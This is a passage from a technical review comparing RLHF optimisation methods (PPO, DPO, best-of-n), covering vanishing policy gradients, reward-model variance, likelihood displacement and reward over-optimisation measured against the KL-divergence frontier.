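where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's parameters can affect its logits. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, this upper limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 100. The average reward does not appear in the bound. A prompt on which all the likely responses are equally bad gives as little gradient as one on which they are all perfect.

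The softmax function is responsible for this. In a simplified policy with one logit per complete response, the exact gradient on the logit of response $y$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-V(x)\big)$$

where $V(x)$ is the policy's expected reward. If all the common responses earn roughly the same reward, the bracket is close to zero for each of them. A rare response may be far better, but then its probability, which multiplies the bracket, is close to zero. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem. Training on a demonstration of the correct response pushes its logit up by $1-p$, which is 0.999 when $p$ is 0.001.

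The difference grows over a training run. Suppose a policy has a single adjustable number, the log-odds of the correct response, and follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Raising the probability of that response from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 1,013 units of training time by policy gradient and 8 by supervised learning. Starting from 0.1, the times are 13 and 3. Razin and colleagues proved a similar separation for linear models. As the standard deviation of the reward shrinks, the time policy gradient needs grows at least as fast as the inverse square of that standard deviation, whereas the time for supervised learning grows only logarithmically.

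PPO has the same problem, because its clipped objective has the same gradient as the expected reward at the start of each batch. Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, but this does not help because they rescale the combined gradient of a batch, in which prompts with varied rewards still outweigh the rest.

To find out how common the problem is, Razin and colleagues trained two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets from the GRUE benchmark. Three datasets contained many prompts on which the starting model's rewards were low and nearly constant. One was NarrativeQA, which contains questions about passages of text. The model often continued the passage instead of answering, so its likely outputs all scored about equally badly. On this dataset, PPO tended to change rewards more for prompts whose rewards varied more at the start. The correlation between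 a prompt's initial reward variation and the change in its reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning.

These correlations could reflect a failure to sample good responses. Razin and colleagues therefore also ran classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could calculate the exact gradient. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels, then rewarded a label outside that set. Even with exact gradients, policy gradient failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised learning reached one quickly.

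Brief supervised fine-tuning before PPO largely removed the problem. On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached an average training reward of 0.101, compared with 0.537 after a supervised stage. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied output did not improve on 0.101. A supervised stage with 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the usual training steps was enough for PPO to reach 96% of the reward it got after the full stage.

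Standard RLHF starts from a fine-tuned model, so it already avoids the worst of the vanishing gradient problem. Razin and colleagues also used small models and did not test rewards learned from human feedback. They found little sign of the problem on IMDB film reviews, which Rafailov and colleagues used as the source of prompts for their sentiment experiment. Vanishing gradients are therefore unlikely to explain PPO's poor performance in that experiment.

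### Accurate reward models and slow training

The variation in rewards depends on the reward model as well as the policy. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. A reward model that scores three responses 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 can have perfect accuracy and still provide almost no gradient.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. An eightfold drop in variance therefore doubles the minimum time. The bound applies to raising either the learned reward or the true one. In a simplified policy with one logit per response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to raise the true reward than training with one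 that misranks nearly every pair, provided that the inaccurate model gives a very high score to a good response.

They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong existing reward model as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by moving the ground-truth rewards closer together without changing their order. Multiplying all rewards by a constant would change the variance without improving the reward model, so they first put all the reward functions on the same scale.

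| Reward used for training | Variance on the starting policy's responses | Accuracy on those responses |
|---|---|---|
| Five learned reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward made much slower progress than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward could even raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions, including one designed to have low variance, so their exact size means little.

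This complicates the experiment in which PPO has access to the true reward. The true reward has no error, but it may not be the easiest reward to optimise. If PPO still lags, the reason may be how the reward is distributed over the policy's responses. That would still be a weakness of the policy gradient, because other methods use only the order of the scores. With a perfectly accurate reward model, best-of-n always picks the best of its samples, however close the scores are. Online DPO is similarly unaffected by close scores when the reward model is used only to pick the better of two responses.

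Over longer runs, the learned rewards stopped raising the true reward sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues also found that policies trained with more accurate reward models had usually drifted less by the time they reached a given true reward, so fast training was not necessarily efficient per nat of drift. A high-variance, inaccurate reward model may therefore look good when training steps are scarce but bad when drift is limited.

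### When the best response becomes rarer first

Learning can be slow even when the starting model often gives the best response. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a problem in which the reference model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. Best-of-n with 26 samples would find one 99% of the time. REINFORCE with exact gradients first makes an optimal response far less likely, even as the expected reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover, a failure they call coverage collapse.

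A smaller example shows how such a decline can begin. Suppose a policy has one excellent response, one that is nearly as good and much more likely, and twenty bad ones with a probability of 0.01 each. The last column shows the probabilities after one exact policy-gradient step with a learning rate of 1.

| Response | Reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.200 | 0.197 |
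| Near miss | 0.9 | 0.600 | 0.617 |
| Twenty bad responses, in total | 0 | 0.200 | 0.186 |

The best response has the largest advantage, but its logit rises by only 0.052, while the near miss's logit rises by 0.096 because the policy produces it three times as often. Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so the best response becomes less likely relative to the near miss. The expected reward still rises, from 0.74 to 0.75.

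This is also a way the optimiser could cause low reward per nat. The frontier policies from the closed-form solution shift each response's logit in proportion to its reward, however common the response is. The policy gradient shifts the logits of common responses more. In this example, its first small steps gain about 14% less reward than a frontier policy with the same KL divergence. But with a KL penalty, the exact gradient for this kind of policy is zero only at the frontier, so the shortfall comes from stopping early. That fits Ziegler and colleagues' observation that longer training largely closed PPO's gap to the best possible reward.

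Huang and colleagues proved that the KL penalty doesn't prevent coverage collapse, since a penalty weak enough to allow nearly the maximum reward is also too weak to keep the best response common. This is less worrying for ordinary RLHF, which uses the penalty to limit how far the policy goes in maximising the learned reward. The result also requires some responses to have intermediate rewards. If only one response is correct and all others earn zero, following the exact gradient in a policy with one logit per response always makes the correct one more likely.

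Their remedy is to repeatedly reset the reference model to the latest policy. Each round can then have a strong penalty for moving away from the reference, which keeps good responses common, while the policy can still move far over many rounds. They proved that simplified versions of PPO and of GRPO, a PPO variant that replaces the value network with a group average, are efficient with such resets, at least for models whose pretrained features stay fixed. Coverage collapse is therefore a flaw of plain REINFORCE with a fixed reference or none, but not of every policy-gradient method. However, resets also remove the fixed limit on total drift, which RLHF developers may want to keep.

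### Bits per episode

A separate argument for inefficiency measures the information in each reward. If a response succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. *bits per sample*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares this with seeing the correct answer, which provides $-\log_2 p$ bits.

| Success rate | Bits from learning "right" or "wrong" | Bits from seeing the correct answer |
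|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 |

The difference is larger for long responses. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token of ordinary training text provides up to 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 later, whereas a verdict after 10,000 generated tokens provides at most 0.0001 bits per token. According to the essay, these are upper limits, and much of the information in internet text is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment.

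Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports an experiment that fits this account. Its reinforcement learning runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each, which provide at most 320,000 bits. An add-on with 3 million trainable parameters should therefore have room for everything the model learns, and training the add-on did work as well as training the whole network. This shows that a small change to the model was enough, but it doesn't show that the model learned at most one bit from each sample.

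Learning can still be fast when each reward carries few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. Its speculative explanation is that nearly all the information in a reward concerns the task, while most of the information in a text is irrelevant to it. It adds that training a model to imitate its own successful responses usually works less well than policy gradient, even though imitation has a loss on every token. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) explains that those extra losses carry little information because the model wrote the responses itself, so the only new information is which ones passed the filter.

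The same reasoning applies to human preferences. A label that says which of two responses is better carries at most one bit, however long the responses are. The 64,832 comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' project therefore contain at most 64,832 bits of human judgement. That limit is the same for DPO and RLHF, so DPO has no informational advantage per label. It may have an advantage per response because of the source of the data. If a person or a stronger model wrote the preferred text, that text can show the policy something it would rarely have produced.

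The one-bit limit also poorly describes RLHF's reinforcement learning stage, where the reward model gives a graded score. A 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits, although the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. By the data-processing argument, these bits add no new information about what people want.

### How direct methods get stuck

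DPO avoids the factor of $p$ that slows the policy gradient. A preference pair whose correct response has a probability of 0.001 starts with a weight of 0.5, like every other pair. In a policy with one logit per response, the softmax denominator cancels from the difference between the two log-probabilities, so the initial gradient on the preferred response's logit has magnitude $\beta/2$ whatever the response's probability.

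But someone must supply that response, and the reference model would need 1,000 attempts on average to produce it. If online DPO drew both responses from the policy, about 0.2% of its pairs would contain exactly one correct response. Averaged over all pairs, its gradient is again proportional to $p$ when $p$ is small. Much of DPO's apparent advantage on rare responses thus depends on the dataset already containing them.

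DPO's gradients can also become small too early. The weight on a pair is $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. It falls from 0.5 at $m=0$ to 0.12 at $m=2$ and 0.007 at $m=5$. The margin $m$ doesn't measure how often the policy gives the preferred response, so the weight can shrink before the policy has learned what it needs to. With $\beta=1$, cutting the rejected response's probability from 0.5 to 0.0034 is enough to reach a margin of 5, even if the preferred response's probability stays at 0.001. The pair would then have almost no further effect on training.

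In practice, the preferred response often becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The probabilities of both responses fall, but the rejected response's probability falls faster, so the loss still decreases. The lost probability goes to other responses, and the displacement is harmless if those are as good as the preferred one.

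To show that this doesn't require a large or messy dataset, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. In Llama-3-8B, training the model to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" took its place.

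The cause is how language models represent tokens. Each token has a vector, and its logit measures how well that vector matches the network's internal state. DPO moves that state along the difference between the preferred token's vector and the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels out, including much of what makes "No" a negative answer. The remaining direction may match "Yes" better than "No".

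The same thing happened when they used DPO to train chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two responses per request from each model and preferred refusals to compliance. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals, and the training favoured one refusal over another. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for the smaller Gemma-2B-IT. Each model's pairs came from its own output before training, so sampling from the model once was not enough to prevent the failure.

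Razin and colleagues prevented the drop by training only on the 5% of pairs whose two responses had the least similar internal representations in the model, and refusal rates rose instead. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is usually harmless there.

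An exact policy-gradient step has some protection against this kind of failure. If the reward model gives harmful answers low scores, moving probability to them lowers the expected reward, which a small enough step along the gradient won't do overall. Real steps use a limited number of samples, so they can still move probability to harmful answers, but if those answers become common, they will appear in later batches and receive low scores. Offline DPO lacks this correction because it never samples answers from the model during training.

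### What belongs to the policy gradient itself

Learning can be slow because the policy takes a long time to find a good response, or because the updates take a long time to make that response common. The factor of $p$ in the second step can be avoided. The natural policy gradient, an older method, adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. In the example with a single log-odds parameter, it cancels the factor exactly, and raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes 6.9 units of time instead of 1,013. But as Razin and colleagues point out in their reward-model paper, the method requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. For an eight-billion-parameter model, that matrix has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries. The slow update is therefore a property of the policy gradients that are practical to compute, not of reinforcement learning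 in general.

The cost of finding a good response is harder to avoid. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, studied models with fixed features and one correct answer per prompt. On prompts where the base model gives the correct answer with probability at least $\alpha$, a variant of policy gradient can reduce the error to $\varepsilon$ with a number of reward checks proportional to

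$$\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how clearly the features separate right from wrong tokens. Supervised learning needs a number of labelled examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. With $\alpha=0.001$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 1,100 against 100. They also proved that no method that only learns whether complete answers are right can do much better than this in the worst case. The extra $1/\alpha$ is the cost of relying on such feedback, and replacing the policy gradient with another update wouldn't remove it.

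When the base model does little better than chance, $1/\alpha$ grows exponentially with the length of the answer. More detailed feedback can prevent this. Someone guessing a six-digit code may need a million attempts if they only learn whether a complete guess is right, but at most 60 if they learn after each digit whether it is right. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu similarly proved that with process rewards, which check a response after every token, the number of reward checks grows linearly with length. On-policy distillation, in which a stronger model scores each token that the policy generates, also gives more detailed feedback.

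Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tried another way to make rewards denser. Their models wrote out reasoning before answering and were rewarded according to how likely that reasoning made a known reference answer. Using the answer's probability as the reward failed on long answers, because the probability was practically zero whatever the reasoning. Using the logarithm of the probability still worked. If better reasoning raises an answer's probability from $e^{-50}$ to $e^{-49}$, the probability hardly changes, but its logarithm rises by 1. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, the logarithmic reward matched or beat a right-or-wrong reward. On long answers, it only matched supervised fine-tuning, and the models stopped writing out much reasoning. The logarithmic reward also requires a reference answer for every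 prompt, which makes the method partly supervised.

In RLHF, the reward model usually gives different scores to most of the fine-tuned policy's responses. A success rate of 0.001 is more typical of a hard mathematics problem than of writing a summary that people like. For typical RLHF tasks, the theory therefore predicts that policy gradients will need many samples, but not that they will end up with less reward at a given KL divergence if training continues long enough.

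## Experiments with a known true reward: reward gained per unit of drift

When people dislike the output of a model trained with RLHF, either the reinforcement learning failed to raise the reward model's score, or it raised the score of a reward model that was wrong. Human ratings of the finished model don't show which happened, so researchers replace the human with a known reward function. If they use PPO to train a model directly on that function, the reward has no error, and any shortfall must have another cause. If they train it on a learned imitation of the function, they can track both this proxy reward and the true reward.

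A known reward function can also score thousands of responses to one prompt with little compute. Those scores are enough to estimate the highest reward any policy could reach at a given KL divergence, so researchers can compare each method with that limit as well as with the other methods.

### PPO against best-of-n

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Their "gold" standard was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-n, and measured the gold score.

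One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest among ten sampled answers, but scored an answer about a tornado highest among a hundred. The proxy gave the tornado answer 0.90 and the sponge answer 0.23, while the gold model gave them −0.34 and 0.48.

Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve that rises and then falls. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

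$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

These $\beta$ coefficients describe how strongly over-optimisation sets in and are unrelated to the penalty coefficient $\beta$. For PPO, a single value of $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ fitted every size of proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller $\beta_{\text{RL}}$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

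The formulas differ in how quickly the returns shrink. Each doubling of $d$ lowers PPO's average reward per unit of $d$ by the same amount, $0.69\,\beta_{\text{RL}}$. For best-of-n, doubling $d$ lowers it by $\beta_{\text{bon}}d$, which grows with $d$. The PPO formula's slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero, so the formula probably fails at very small $d$, and we can't use it to tell which method gains more from the first nat.

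Random noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and true reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward still brings half a point of true reward on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to a different kind of error, in which the proxy misjudges unusual responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

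PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same true reward, and it drifted much further before the true reward began to fall. Part of the reason is that Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all the runs, so nothing in the objective discouraged drift from the reference model. Without the penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas best-of-n's divergence grows only with $\log n$.

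When Gao and colleagues added a penalty, PPO reached a higher proxy reward at the same divergence, so the runs without a penalty had drifted further than necessary to reach a given proxy reward. But the true reward at a given divergence did not measurably improve, and the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to PPO's hyperparameters, most of which they left at their default values.

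PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when their true reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. At first, best-of-n has a somewhat higher true reward for the same proxy reward, but PPO's true reward eventually peaks higher. Someone who cared about the quality of the final responses and not about drift would have chosen PPO. The two methods exploited the proxy to a similar degree at very different KL divergences, which is part of why Gao and colleagues rejected KL divergence as a measure for comparing methods.

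### The highest reward at each divergence

To see how much either method could improve, we have to compare it not only with the other method but also with the frontier described earlier, which is the highest expected reward at each KL divergence.

The frontier has a simple form when the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The optimal policy then moves the whole bell curve of rewards up by $\sigma^2/\beta$ without changing its width, at a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

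$$\text{largest possible gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

One nat of divergence can raise reward by at most $1.41\sigma$, and four nats by at most $2.83\sigma$. Because quadrupling the divergence only doubles the maximum gain, every method that stays near the frontier gains less reward per nat as divergence grows. A low ratio of reward to divergence late in training is therefore not evidence of a bad optimiser.

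*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved that the same expression is an upper limit whenever the reward distribution's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. In that case $\sigma$ measures how quickly the tails fall off. The limit applies to any policy, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it. A reference model that occasionally produces outstanding responses can have a higher limit, because heavier tails leave more reward to gain.

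Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found an exact expression that holds for any reward distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big]$$

This follows because the log-ratio $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $r/\beta$ minus a constant. Its average under $\pi^*$ minus its average under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is therefore the reward gain divided by $\beta$. This difference is also the sum of the two divergences. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C and $\beta=1$, the divergences are 0.32 and 0.33 nats, and the expected reward rises by 0.65.

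Using this in practice requires knowing the frontier before any policy has reached it. Like Ziegler and colleagues, Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate it by weighting each response sampled from the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Repeating the calculation for many values of $\beta$ gives the whole curve without training anything.

### How close best-of-n comes

Best-of-n reweights responses by their rank. If a response scores higher than a fraction $u$ of the reference model's responses, best-of-n multiplies its probability by about $nu^{n-1}$. With $n=16$, a response at the top becomes 16 times as likely, while a median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely. No response becomes more than $n$ times as likely, which keeps the divergence small.

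For normally distributed rewards, the gain from best-of-n is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution.

| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Largest possible gain at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | $0.56\sigma$ | $0.62\sigma$ |
| 4 | 0.64 | $1.03\sigma$ | $1.13\sigma$ |
| 16 | 1.84 | $1.77\sigma$ | $1.92\sigma$ |
| 100 | 3.62 | $2.51\sigma$ | $2.69\sigma$ |
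| 1,000 | 5.91 | $3.24\sigma$ | $3.44\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | $3.85\sigma$ | $4.05\sigma$ |

Best-of-n gets 91% to 95% of the possible gain throughout the table. A policy on the frontier would need 1.56 nats to match best-of-16, a saving of less than 0.3 nats.

The divergences in the table come from the formula that Gao and colleagues used, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which many papers treated as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. Always giving the good one is a drift of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, and best-of-n can never drift further than that. The formula gives 1.84 nats at $n=16$ and grows without limit. It is accurate when each possible response is so improbable that the $n$ samples rarely include the same one twice,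 which is typical of long texts. Any error the formula introduced into Gao and colleagues' curves would have overstated best-of-n's drift, so correcting it could only widen best-of-n's lead over PPO.

Two theoretical papers explain why best-of-n stays so close to the frontier. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that, as responses get longer, the best-of-n policy approaches the optimal policy with the same divergence. The proof assumes that the model chooses each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result to models in which earlier tokens influence later ones. Both results let $n$ grow exponentially with response length, so they guarantee little for best-of-16 on a real model.

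How close best-of-n comes to optimal also depends on how the rewards are distributed. If responses are scored only as right or wrong and ties are broken at random, best-of-n lies exactly on the frontier, because it makes correct responses more likely without changing their probabilities relative to one another. It does worse when a few responses are far better than the rest. If rewards follow an exponential distribution, best-of-16 gains 2.38 standard deviations, while the best policy with the same divergence gains 3.29.

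Best-of-n can also do worse when the spread of rewards varies between prompts. Suppose that rewards have a standard deviation of 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half. Best-of-16 diverges by 1.84 nats on each half and gains 3.53 on average. An optimal policy with the same average divergence would diverge nine times as much on the second half as on the first, and would gain 4.28. A single KL penalty across all prompts, as in RLHF, produces this allocation if the optimisation succeeds.

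Even so, best-of-n is a demanding standard for reward gained per nat. A method can gain much less reward per nat and still be useful, because best-of-n has to generate $n$ responses each time someone asks a question. At $n=10{,}000$, it would generate as many responses for 200 questions as Ziegler and colleagues' PPO generated in an entire training run. The number of samples also grows exponentially with the divergence. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per question, so best-of-n cannot practically reach much of the range in which PPO operates.

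Developers can avoid sampling n responses per prompt at inference by training a model on the responses that best-of-n selects. Beirami and colleagues give Meta's Llama 2 as an example. But the resulting model is a trained policy like any other, so it is not guaranteed to stay as close to the frontier as best-of-n.

### The sentiment experiment that favoured DPO

The most influential comparison between DPO and PPO with a known reward comes from the 2023 paper that introduced DPO. Rafailov and colleagues gave GPT-2-large, a small language model fine-tuned on film reviews, the first two to eight tokens of a review and the task of continuing it in a positive tone. A pretrained sentiment classifier provided the true reward.

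For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations from the fine-tuned model and ranked them with the classifier. Four continuations make six pairs, so DPO was trained on 150,000 comparisons. They trained one version of PPO with a reward model learned from the same pairs, and another, PPO-GT, directly on the classifier's score. For PPO-GT they tried both a standard software library with its default settings and their own implementation, which normalised the rewards, used batches of 1,024 and was tuned further.

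"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reports 22 training runs across all methods, varying how strongly each run held the policy to the reference model. It measured average reward and KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence, ahead of both versions of PPO.

Because PPO-GT was trained on the true reward, reward-model error can't explain why it did worse than DPO, but weak tuning could. Rafailov and colleagues report varying mainly PPO's target KL divergence, which they set to 3, 6, 9 or 12 nats. These targets allowed more drift than the task needed. Suppose the classifier gives most continuations a score near 0 or 1, and half of the fine-tuned model's continuations are positive. A policy that produced only the positive half, in the original proportions, would have a near-perfect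 score at a divergence of 0.69 nats. Even if only one continuation in ten were positive, 2.3 nats would be enough.

So PPO's lowest KL target probably allowed more drift than a near-perfect score required. Implementations with a KL target commonly weaken the penalty whenever the divergence is below the target. If this one did, the penalty did little to limit unnecessary drift until the policy had already moved too far. A fixed penalty would have been a fairer test of whether PPO can reach a high reward with little drift. Ziegler and colleagues also succeeded with longer PPO training on a similar task, so the shortfall is probably avoidable, at least on tasks this simple.

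The data also suited DPO unusually well. All the pairs came from the reference model, which DPO started from, so they covered the responses that model was likely to give. The labels had no noise, because the preferred continuation was always the one with the higher classifier score. Human preference datasets often lack both advantages. The experiment therefore shows what DPO can do under nearly ideal conditions, but not whether its lead came from the loss or the favourable data.

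Two later papers reused the task to test improvements to DPO. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from GPT-2-large and used the same classifier. They noticed that DPO's drift grew faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. Their variants add a loss term that limits this imbalance token by token, and gained more reward than DPO at the same divergence.

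Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, used a different classifier. DPO uses only which of two responses is better, so a pair scored 0.51 and 0.49 counts as much as one scored 0.99 and 0.01. Their version requires a wider margin when the difference in reward is larger. They pooled the results of both methods and looked for those that no other result beat on both reward and divergence. With 5,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, all of these came from their version, and with 7,500 pairs, 66% did.

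Both papers compared DPO with its own variants on this task rather than with PPO, so neither tests the original ranking. They show that small changes to the loss improved on DPO's 2023 curve, so that curve was not the best attainable. Amini and colleagues' result also suggests that the size of a reward difference carries useful information. PPO uses this information when it has the true reward, while DPO discards it. This makes it seem even more likely that PPO-GT did worse than DPO because of how the researchers ran it.

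### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct methods over-optimise too, even though they have no separate reward model whose errors could be exploited. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses. The true reward was not strictly known in this experiment. In place of a gold score, they used how often GPT-4 rated the model's summary above the one in the dataset.

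DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the implicit rewards of the two responses grows. SLiC, a hinge loss, stops falling once the margin reaches a set value. IPO, a squared loss, rises again if the margin overshoots its target.

With all three, the win rate rose and then declined as $\beta$ fell and the policies drifted further. IPO was the least prone to this decline and generally drifted less at the same $\beta$. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO.

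With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of one pass through the data. After that, the summaries got worse as the divergence kept growing. The usual training statistics did not reveal this decline. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit rewards on preference pairs had little relation to the win rate.

Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted these curves well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But their best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well. These fits are good evidence that over-optimisation follows a regular pattern in direct methods, but poor evidence that direct methods over-optimise in the same way as PPO.

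The likely cause is that DPO's loss is computed only on responses in the dataset, so it does not directly constrain the probability of other responses. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. Another symptom was that models relied on length as a sign of quality, especially smaller models and those with a stronger penalty.

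A weak penalty is dangerous for both kinds of training, because even a small overestimate of a response's reward can then lead the policy to produce that response most of the time, as in the earlier example of the unseen response. In RLHF, a developer can look for such errors in the reward model before training the policy, but in DPO the reward is implicit in the policy, so the errors can't be caught before they change the model's behaviour.

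The experiment did not include PPO, so it can't show which method over-optimises more. It does suggest that DPO's efficiency in the 2023 sentiment result may not carry over to human preferences. The sentiment labels came from the true reward without noise, so DPO had few errors to amplify.

### Trained policies against the measured limit

The most direct recent test, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple, compares trained policies with the estimated frontier itself. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and responding safely to harmful requests with the chat model Zephyr-7B. They estimated the frontier from 10,000 responses per prompt and compared it with PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-n. For the trained methods, they searched widely over hyperparameters and reported the run with the best balance of reward and divergence.

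Best-of-n was on or near the frontier at every value of $n$. PPO, GRPO and DPO were all substantially below it at every divergence tested. Since the researchers measured reward with the same model that PPO and GRPO had optimised, errors in that model can't explain why those two methods fell short.

At the high end, best-of-n and the estimated frontier agree partly because of how the frontier is estimated. The estimate reweights 10,000 responses, so its average reward can't exceed the highest reward among them, which is also the reward that best-of-10,000 delivers. The true frontier may be higher there. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates converge slowly when the penalty is weak. If the estimated frontier is too low, the trained policies fall even further short of the true one than the comparison suggests.

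This seems to support the optimiser explanation, because policy gradient methods had the exact reward and a broad search over settings, yet still drifted further than necessary for the reward they gained. Monteiro Paes and colleagues interpret the gap as a structural limitation of these methods. However, DPO, which has no policy gradient, also fell short, so abandoning reinforcement learning did not solve the problem. DPO's result is harder to interpret because it was trained on the preference pairs used to train the reward model, not on the scores used to evaluate it.

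Best-of-n also has an advantage over any trained policy because it applies the reward model to fresh responses for every test prompt. A trained policy must respond well to new prompts using what it learned from the training prompts, without the reward model. Some of the gap may therefore come from how well the training generalises, or how much the network can represent, rather than how well PPO optimises.

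Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave the cause open. They suggest that PPO and GRPO may fall short because they see far fewer responses per prompt during training than best-of-n uses at its larger settings. That would suggest that reinforcement learning is sample-inefficient, and more computation could reduce the gap. They also suggest that the rewards may be badly calibrated, citing work in which recalibration closed the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. If that result holds on their tasks, a policy gradient with better-scaled rewards can come close to best-of-n in reward per nat of drift, and the update rule did not keep it below the frontier.

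## Benchmark comparisons: how much tuning decides the winner

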